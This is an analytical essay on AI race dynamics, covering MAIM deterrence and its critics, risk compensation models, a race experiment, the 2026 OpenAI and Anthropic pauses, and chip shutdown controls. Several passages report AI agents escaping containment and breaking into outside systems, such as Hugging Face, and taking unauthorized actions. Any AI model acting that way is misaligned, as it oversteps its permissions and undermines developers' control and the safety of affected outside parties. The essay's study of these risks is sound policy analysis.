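A state has to know that its rival is close to superintelligence before it can decide to intervene. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it might not find out in time. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than competing American models. The United States alone has at least a dozen advanced AI developers, and a breakthrough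 at any of them might come too quickly for a rival to react.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be dangerous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, and order sabotage. Or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing. Each government would also have reason to mislead the other about its progress, and spies sent to watch a project could steal its secrets to speed up their own side's work.

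Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack without any doctrine to justify it. But they also expect and want governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they recognise the danger. If that happened, a government would find it easier to sabotage a rival on weak evidence.

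A threat also needs a red line that both sides recognise. Hendrycks suggests "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly objects that this line is unclear and hard to monitor. Research is automated gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can improve its abilities after training. By the time research was fully automated, it might be too late to intervene.

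MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to press its rival to accept inspections. But without inspections, the state may not know when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, so the threat is hard to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example only partly answers MIRI's objection, because an increase in automated research inside a company is much easier to miss or deny than a national blackout.

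Sabotage might also fail, or lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a developer can rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere. They add that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good agreement on red lines. In a comment below the essay, a defender of MAIM calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because it could protect a data centre as well as concrete would.

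Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticised MAIM within weeks of its publication, calling the threat "unilateral and coercive". They doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats that doubt. The three analysts also feared that both governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

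Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage against a real bid for dominance, but it does not justify attacking a company that is building a better programming assistant. The critics' main point is that governments will struggle to tell the two cases apart.

### Security that also blocks sabotage

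A company with a valuable model has to guard it against criminals and disloyal employees, and has to stop the AI itself from escaping, as OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. Most of these precautions would also hinder a foreign saboteur. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. But he also notes that most ways of protecting an AI industry add little to a state's offensive power. This should reassure a rival that worries about present threats, though less so one that fears what the protected project will eventually produce.

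Access control determines which people and programs can reach a training system. A company might require two employees to approve any change, monitor the system for tampering and disconnect it from the internet. These precautions make covert sabotage harder, and a foreign intelligence service that discovered them could not tell whom the company wanted to keep out. But every serious AI developer needs them, including one with no interest in helping its government dominate others, so they are poor evidence of a bid for power. They are more likely to cause trouble by leaving a rival without information, because an intelligence service that has lost its sources inside a company may assume the worst about what the company is doing.

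Protecting a model's weights is harder to reconcile with MAIM. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they also list weight theft among the acts of sabotage that states use to restrain each other. Theft narrows the gap between the two sides without stopping the rival's project, and it may remove the motive for a more violent attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own AI industry fell behind. A company that makes theft impossible therefore removes one of the less dangerous ways for a rival to catch up.

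In principle, a developer could keep criminals out without keeping out the best foreign spies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five levels of security. The third should stop criminal gangs, while the fifth should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. But a developer would find it hard to stop at the third, because criminals eventually acquire many of the tools that states develop. An AI system trying to escape might also be a better hacker than any gang, so containing it could take as much security as keeping out a hostile state. Preventing loss of control is one of the main purposes of MAIM, but the security it requires would make sabotage much harder.

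Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening data centres only when others could see it as a drastic escalation. Ordinary computer security should not be seen that way, even when it is very good.

Dispersal is hard to interpret because companies have commercial reasons for it. They spread out partly because few places can supply enough electricity. As a result, Mueller points out, the American AI industry is already so large and varied that an enemy would struggle to cripple it. Backup power is just as ambiguous. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Companies install it to avoid interrupting their customers, but it would also reduce the effect of an attack on the electricity supply. Colgan and colleagues worry that it could also keep a dangerous AI running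 after its own government had cut off grid power.

A rival could learn more from burial, because a company has no ordinary commercial reason to wait three to five times as long for a building. The rival could fairly conclude that the owner expected an attack, but not that the owner planned to dominate anyone. A state that merely feared sabotage would have the same reason to build underground, and MAIM would give every state with an advanced project that fear. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state which hardened its project in defiance of warnings and demands for negotiation would provide "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". They assume that only an aggressor would insist on protection, much as Senator Connally assumed that only an aggressor could object to NATO.

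An understanding not to bury the largest training sites still makes sense. Governments would give up little by accepting it, because burial is so impractical. Violations would also be hard to hide, because burying a site takes years of excavation. The understanding would resemble the American promise in 1922 not to fortify islands near Japan. An understanding to keep computer security weak would be a bad idea, because nobody could verify it and thieves would benefit most.

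### When the nuclear comparison would hold

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is easy to detect. MAIM would similarly require rivals to detect a bid for superintelligence while they could still stop it. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this, because they expect such a project to need the largest data centres and to be distinguishable from most civilian AI. Governments could make such a project easier to identify by keeping training sites separate from the computers that run AI for their armed forces. But Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or to train with far fewer chips.

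Sabotage would also have to be reliable. MIRI cites an estimate that the malicious program Stuxnet damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is spoiled can restart from the last good copy of the model. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. These games were informal, but they suggest that sabotage may only delay a determined rival.

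The threat of delay is not enough to deter a government if the prize is large. Suppose it values winning at 100 times the cost of its project, and its rivals can stop the project with probability *p*. The attempt is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*) × 100 is greater than 1, so the rivals must succeed more than 99 times in 100 to deter it. If winning were worth only twice the cost, a success rate above 50% would be enough. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state also has little to lose by defying the threat, because being sabotaged would leave it about as badly off as giving up its programme.

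Threatening wider war would make defiance riskier, but MIRI warns that it would also replace deterrence by denial, which tends to be more stable, with a threat of punishment that could easily escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it fails to deter, because it slows the rival and forces it to spend money on protection. This is an argument for sabotage as a way of competing, and much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence no longer holds, because nuclear deterrence is valuable for preventing attacks.

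Finally, superintelligence would have to give a decisive advantage, or no sensible government would risk a war to deny it to a rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would have to bring a very rapid leap in military power and undermine nuclear deterrence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could undermine deterrence. A first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon would be enormously complex, nobody could test it beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Mazarr doubts that there would be a sudden leap, expecting progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields.

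Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on states being willing to sabotage a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. If a lead in AI would not bring such an advantage, a state could tolerate its rival's lead and would have no need to attack. If it would, preventing it might justify the risk of sabotage, but the leading state would also be willing to continue against very poor odds, and the race would become harder to deter as the value of winning rose.

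Governments will act on what they believe about the prize, whether or not they are right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that MAIM can restrain a government only if its leaders already believe in MAIM. Even then, the standoff would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will shrink the facilities that a rival has to find and disable. Hendrycks and colleagues need it to last long enough for states to agree on something safer, though they do not intend it to last for decades.

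## Whether better recovery makes AI developers take more risk

The size of the prize also affects how much risk a developer takes with its own systems. Working faster improves its chance of winning but makes accidents more likely, and fear of an accident is one reason to slow down. Backups, spare equipment and practised response teams make accidents less damaging, so the developer may respond by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. Whether this cancels the benefit of better recovery depends on how much protection the developer gets and who else an accident would harm.

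### Why half a remedy can be worse than none

Suppose a developer gains 100 if it wins a race against a rival whose pace does not change, and loses 200 if it has an accident. Careful work gives it a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent chance of an accident. Fast work raises these to 60 per cent and 20 per cent. Careful work is therefore worth 40 − 10 = 30 on average and fast work is worth 60 − 40 = 20, so the developer works carefully. Better recovery changes the calculation by reducing the loss from each accident.

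| Share of the accident's cost that recovery removes | Value of careful work | Value of fast work | Developer's choice | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Careful | 10 |
| Half | 35 | 40 | Fast | 20 |
| 80 per cent | 38 | 52 | Fast | 8 |

When recovery halves the damage from each accident, the developer switches to fast work and has four times as many accidents, so expected damage doubles. When recovery removes 80 per cent of the damage, the developer still works fast, but each accident does so little damage that the expected total falls below its original level.

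Working fast adds 20 to the developer's expected winnings and 15 percentage points to its chance of an accident. The developer therefore gains from working fast once the damage from an accident is less than 20 ÷ 0.15, or about 133, which happens when recovery removes more than a third of the damage. At that point expected damage jumps from about 7 to about 27. It then stays above 10, its level with no recovery, until recovery removes three-quarters of the damage from an accident.

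Losing the race may also harm the developer. Suppose an accident again reduces the developer's payoff by 200, and losing reduces it by 80. Careful work is then worth 40 − 48 − 10 = −18 and fast work 60 − 32 − 40 = −12, so the developer works fast. If greater resilience cuts the harm from losing to 40, careful work is worth 6 and fast work 4, so the developer switches to careful work. Protection against a rival's victory therefore slows the race, unlike protection against one's own accidents, which speeds it up.

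Many measures reduce both the harm from an accident and the harm from losing the race. A country whose hospitals and factories can run without AI is better protected against failures of its own AI and against a rival that gains the lead. If such a measure halved both harms, to 100 and 40, fast work would be worth 24 and careful work 11. With these numbers, the reduced fear of accidents outweighs the reduced fear of losing.

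The example's most serious omission is harm to others. Suppose each accident also costs outsiders 300, which the developer does not pay. Their expected loss is 15 if the developer works carefully and 60 if it works fast. Recovery that removes 80 per cent of the developer's own cost would then raise total expected damage from 25 to 68, because the developer would switch to working fast. If the same measure protected outsiders equally well, the total would fall to 20. Recovery is therefore more dangerous when it protects only the developer, as when a company restores its own systems overnight while its customers spend months repairing theirs.

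The example also holds the rival's pace fixed. If recovery halves the loss from an accident but the rival speeds up too, the developer's chance of winning with fast work might fall back to 40 per cent. Fast work would then be worth only 20, less than the 30 it was worth before the developer had any recovery measures. The developer may still be unable to slow down, because it would win even less often by working carefully against a faster rival.

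Real developers do not know these probabilities, and they can choose among many speeds. Some preparations, such as a team that can stop a test early, make accidents less likely as well as less harmful. No plan covers every accident, however. A developer that can recover from ordinary failures may speed up as a result, and so become more exposed to a rare catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

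### Early models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presented one of the first formal models of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out a version in which each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy all the technology's value for everyone.

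The winner's choice of safety depends on enmity, the model's measure of how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, a developer considers losing to a rival 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. If all the developers know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.8, safety falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5 per cent. As in the second half of the worked example, developers are more careful when they have less to fear from losing.

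Armstrong and his colleagues did not include recovery in their model, but it is easy to add. If recovery halves the loss from a disaster, a rival's victory that used to be 40 per cent as bad as a disaster becomes 80 per cent as bad. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent, and expected damage rises by a quarter even though each disaster does half as much damage. Partial recovery can backfire in this way even when a developer can choose any level of safety. With a lead of only 0.2, however, the same recovery would reduce expected damage by a quarter, because the developer was already taking so much risk that it could not add much more. Recovery is most likely to backfire with developers that are already fairly careful.

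Bova and colleagues examined the windfall clause, a way to make losing less painful. Developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits if they win. If the winner gives half to causes that every developer values as highly as its own profits, enmity halves. In the example above, that would lower the chance of disaster from 62.5 back to 25 per cent. Donations to causes that the developers value less would have a smaller effect. The winner would also have to keep its promise, and a company with such powerful technology might be able to ignore the courts.

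A disaster in this model harms everybody equally, whereas *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives each developer a separate loss from disaster, on top of losing the prize. The lost prize limits risk compensation. Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize of 1, and a disaster would cause each of them a further loss of 1. Avoiding a certain disaster is then worth 1.5 to each developer, 1 for the further loss and 0.5 for an even chance of the prize. Recovery that removed the whole further loss would still leave 0.5 as a reason to be careful. A developer that expects an accident to put it out of the race therefore stays cautious even if it can repair the damage.

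Jensen and colleagues were mainly interested in the price of computing power. Developers in their model divide their computing power between safety and performance. Cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if safety gets much harder to achieve as performance improves. A small subsidy to one developer can also make disaster more likely, but a large enough subsidy makes it very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Better recovery can likewise increase the danger if the improvement is small, though a large improvement would reduce it.

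### Does safety research slow the race?

In the early models, developers choose once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions, and it advances at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

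Whether the firms race depends on how this hazard compares with the profit from getting ahead. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Between those values, the firms may either race constantly or sustain a slower pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

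With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A steady hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so the firms could keep pace with safety research. If each firm could save half of its future profits after a disaster, it would act roughly as if the hazard were 0.45. The firms could then no longer sustain the slower pace, even though disasters would be no less likely at any given speed. Faster safety research would help. If *g* rose to 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the firms could hold back again.

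Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that more productive safety research makes companies race faster. In his model, three companies start with the first AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and work towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes a constant share of its computing power to making AI more capable. When they race, that share is 50 per cent, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the share would be 0.06 per cent, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

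The gap is so large because a racing company ignores most of the benefit of delay. A month's delay costs the group only 0.25 per cent of its discounted future profits, so under a common rule even a small reduction in danger makes the month worthwhile. A racing company bears only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the reduction it requires, to 0.75 per cent. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals raises this by another 7.5 percentage points, to 8.25 per cent. The company will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

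If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which would bring the chance back up to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tested, this risk compensation, in the form of faster racing, cancelled only 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

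The two models disagree because they treat danger differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research raises the highest speed at which firms can work safely, so they give up less by staying within that limit. In Gan's, every speed is dangerous, and safety research only reduces the danger. Gan's assumption seems closer to the present state of the field, since there is no agreement on where a safe limit lies. After several of its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe problems.

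Gan's percentages are much less certain than the direction of his result. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. When he assumed a 25 per cent chance instead, the common rule lowered it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The companies in his model also cannot change their plans when a rival slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint arises mainly through such responses.

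### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people recruited online behaved in a race, whereas models assume that people calculate. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. It paid 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

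The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone farther won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

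Lowering this maximum resembles protecting a developer against its own accidents, so risk compensation predicts that players will make unsafe choices more often. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, but they found no difference. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices.

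This is only weak evidence against risk compensation, because a little unsafe play was attractive in every version. Suppose a race lasted nine rounds and the rival always played safe. A player who also played safe would tie and receive 50. One unsafe round would be enough to win outright. Even in the 90 per cent version, that round would carry only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the expected prize would rise from 50 to 90.

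The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. When the race was level and a player's own last choice was safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development by a factor of about 1.8. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced those odds by about a quarter.

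The effect of a rival's choice is fairly robust. The effect of falling behind is less certain, because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A larger lead also did not appear to make players more careful when they had just gained on a safe rival by choosing unsafe development. The players were individuals competing for small sums, and their accidents harmed nobody else. Still, the results suggest that what a developer sees its rivals doing may affect its behaviour more than moderate changes in its own risk do.

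### Evidence from roads and medicine

Researchers have looked for risk compensation most thoroughly on the roads. The best-known evidence for it is a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without legally required safety devices in cars, but Peltzman concluded that changes in drivers' behaviour and other offsetting changes had cancelled virtually all of the gain. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people in cars at the expense of pedestrians, the same transfer of harm to outsiders as in the worked example.

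A German study compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. The company's taxis had 747 accidents over three years, and those with anti-lock brakes had no fewer than the others. Observers who rode in the taxis found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply.

Some of the best evidence that protection doesn't make people take more risk comes from seat belts. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as their seat-belt laws changed. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the federal government had estimated, and found no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. Their method is more convincing than Peltzman's because it compares states that changed their laws at different times and doesn't depend on projecting what road deaths would have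 been without regulation.

Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is a closer parallel to recovery because it works only after an accident. At different times, American states passed laws that made it easier to obtain, and economists disagree about whether these laws reduced deaths. In a 2017 working paper, Daniel Rees and colleagues estimated that they reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 11 per cent. A year later, Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found no overall reduction, and a 14 per cent increase in the Midwest. They argued that making overdoses less deadly had encouraged some people to take more opioids. This disagreement suggests that researchers won't be able to measure precisely how better recovery affects risk-taking by AI companies, which have far fewer accidents.

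This evidence suggests that extra risk-taking could plausibly offset some of the benefit of better recovery, but is unlikely to offset all of it in most cases. AI developers might compensate more than drivers do, because a driver with good brakes can still die in a crash, while executives who approve a dangerous test usually face only financial and legal consequences. Executives also have rivals who benefit if they hesitate. But a company can write down its limits in advance and employ people to enforce them, which few drivers do.

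### Resilience as a way to win

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, Jackson (2026) gives companies and governments a selfish reason to invest in recovery. He describes the development of advanced AI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries and companies collect the benefits of using it. He expects frequent accidents during the marathon because unpredictable AI systems will be working inside complicated, closely connected infrastructure. The winner would be whoever gains the most after subtracting the losses from those accidents, and that may not be whoever developed advanced AI first.

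In his main illustration, the runner-up acquires the technology later but has 5 per cent lower costs from accidents. Suppose AI brings each side benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 90. The leader gains 10 a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 85.5, gains 14.5. If the leader started three years earlier, the runner-up would overtake it a little less than seven years after its own start. If the leader's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year while it kept using AI, and the runner-up would gain about 3.

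The argument depends heavily on accidents doing almost as much harm as AI does good. If the leader's costs were only 20 a year, the same 5 per cent advantage would be worth 1 a year and the runner-up would need 240 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage. He presents resilience as a hedge against not knowing how bad accidents will be, which is a more modest claim than saying it will decide the race.

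If governments believed Jackson, those that expected to lose the sprint would have less reason to rush. A country that can adopt AI later, learn from the leader's mistakes and avoid the leader's development debts does not lose everything by coming second. In the worked example, this makes losing less damaging and careful work more attractive. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats risk management as a source of national advantage, so both governments have room to change their view.

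The leader might instead use its resilience to deploy AI faster. Jackson points out that the leader may have only a short time before others obtain the same technology, so it will want to collect benefits quickly. If it can recover from accidents better than others, it can put AI into more hospitals, banks and power companies before anyone catches up. Resilience would then add another contest to the race.

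The kind of resilience matters too. Jackson recommends limits on how quickly AI agents can act, narrow permissions and ways of running infrastructure by hand. The first two prevent one company's accident from spreading to others, so they help everyone, including rivals. A company that insures itself or keeps a private reserve of equipment protects only itself. Companies that see resilience as a competitive advantage may also keep the lessons of their accidents to themselves. Jackson notes a related problem from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when businesses hesitated to invest in protection that a careless neighbour could undo. Shared standards would address this better than competition would.

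### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In the summer of 2026, accidents interrupted work at two rival AI developers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next flagship model. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August (Fortune, 2026).

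OpenAI had already delayed Astra's release that month because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models for such a reason. OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, did not publicly follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that only days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on.

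Anthropic had also slowed some of its work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses three break-ins by its models and a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. After the break-ins, the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features. OODA Loop reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, though some high-risk work was still on hold.

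Each company paused because of its own accidents and announced most of the details weeks later, so neither pause could serve as an example while it was happening. These events therefore do not show that one company's restraint persuades another to slow down. They also do not show a rival rushing to exploit a pause. Anthropic's public confidence in mid-August gave outsiders the impression that it was working at full speed, when part of its work had stopped.

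That kind of secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the safety threshold, a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, firms therefore keep to a slower pace only if each can find out about the other's progress soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a simpler race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm has too little confidence that its rival is rational, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Better information usually helps, but it can also lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

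The pauses are better evidence of what developers lose in an accident. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Losing time is a serious setback in a race, so a developer has a reason to avoid accidents even when the victims cannot make it pay compensation. Better recovery would weaken that reason, because a company that could isolate a failed test and resume the rest of its work within a day would have less to fear from the next failure.

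Both companies used the time to improve their controls. Anthropic built a monitor similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune. Such a monitor stops some accidents before they harm anyone else, so rewarding it is safer than rewarding faster recovery of the company's own servers. Risk compensation would appear later, if the companies came to trust the new controls and approved tests they would previously have refused. To find out whether that happened, outsiders would need to know which tests the companies refused, as well as how many accidents they had.

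Neither company was keeping a promise to stop. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. In its August post, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" that would apply across the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case again in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

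Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a much weaker agreement on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies work. Gan concludes in a paper dated November that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

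The accord could still make the race less dangerous. In Gan's model, raising safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of every company's computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, even if the companies put all the rest into faster research. That would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement, but Gan's model does not test whether the audits would increase safety work that much. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

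A company that slowed down alone could reduce the risk, but by less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three companies adopted the rule's pace, the others would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. That fall is about 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals slow down here because the prize is large compared with what they would keep if they lost. If the prize were smaller, they might respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

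A common rule would also have to be enforceable. Even if every company agreed to it, a company could improve its chance of winning by secretly working faster, so the companies would need a way to check how much computing power each was using.

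## Shutdown controls in AI chips and international agreements

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, so engineers could build limits on computing power into the hardware, including a way to shut the chips down. The effect on a race depends on who controls the shutdown switch. A country whose AI runs on chips that a rival can shut down depends on that rival's restraint, even if the rival installed the control to prevent an accident.

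### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. It made a slower chip, the H20, for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

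David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied on 5 August that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that such a control would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The regulator published no evidence of a switch when it summoned the company.

But China did have grounds for suspicion. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report any chip found in the wrong place. The bill's supporters wanted to stop smuggling into China. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who backed a similar bill in the House, had told Reuters he also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. In August Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices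 in some shipments of AI servers.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so another computer closer to the server cannot answer in its place.

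The location check does not stop the chip from working, but engineers could use the same protected key to make the chip require a valid licence before it starts, as Foster wanted. A buyer would struggle to tell from outside whether a chip could only report its location or could also be stopped from running. Jervis described the same difficulty with weapons that serve both defence and attack.

Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips fell sharply, with H20 sales dropping from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The American ban explains part of the fall, but after the US government lifted it, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, as Bloomberg reported in August.

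Fear of a kill switch was probably only one of Beijing's reasons. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about Nvidia helped with that whether or not the regulator believed it.

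In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip. It was still the best Nvidia chip that China could buy in November 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If China switches to its own chips, an American shutdown control will reach fewer Chinese computers.

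The United States can also cut off computing power without building controls into chips. Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days before the rules appeared, a China Daily editorial had accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China.

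### A switch for everyone

Also in May 2025, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that countries build and control an "Off Switch" together. This would be the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt the most advanced AI work on demand.

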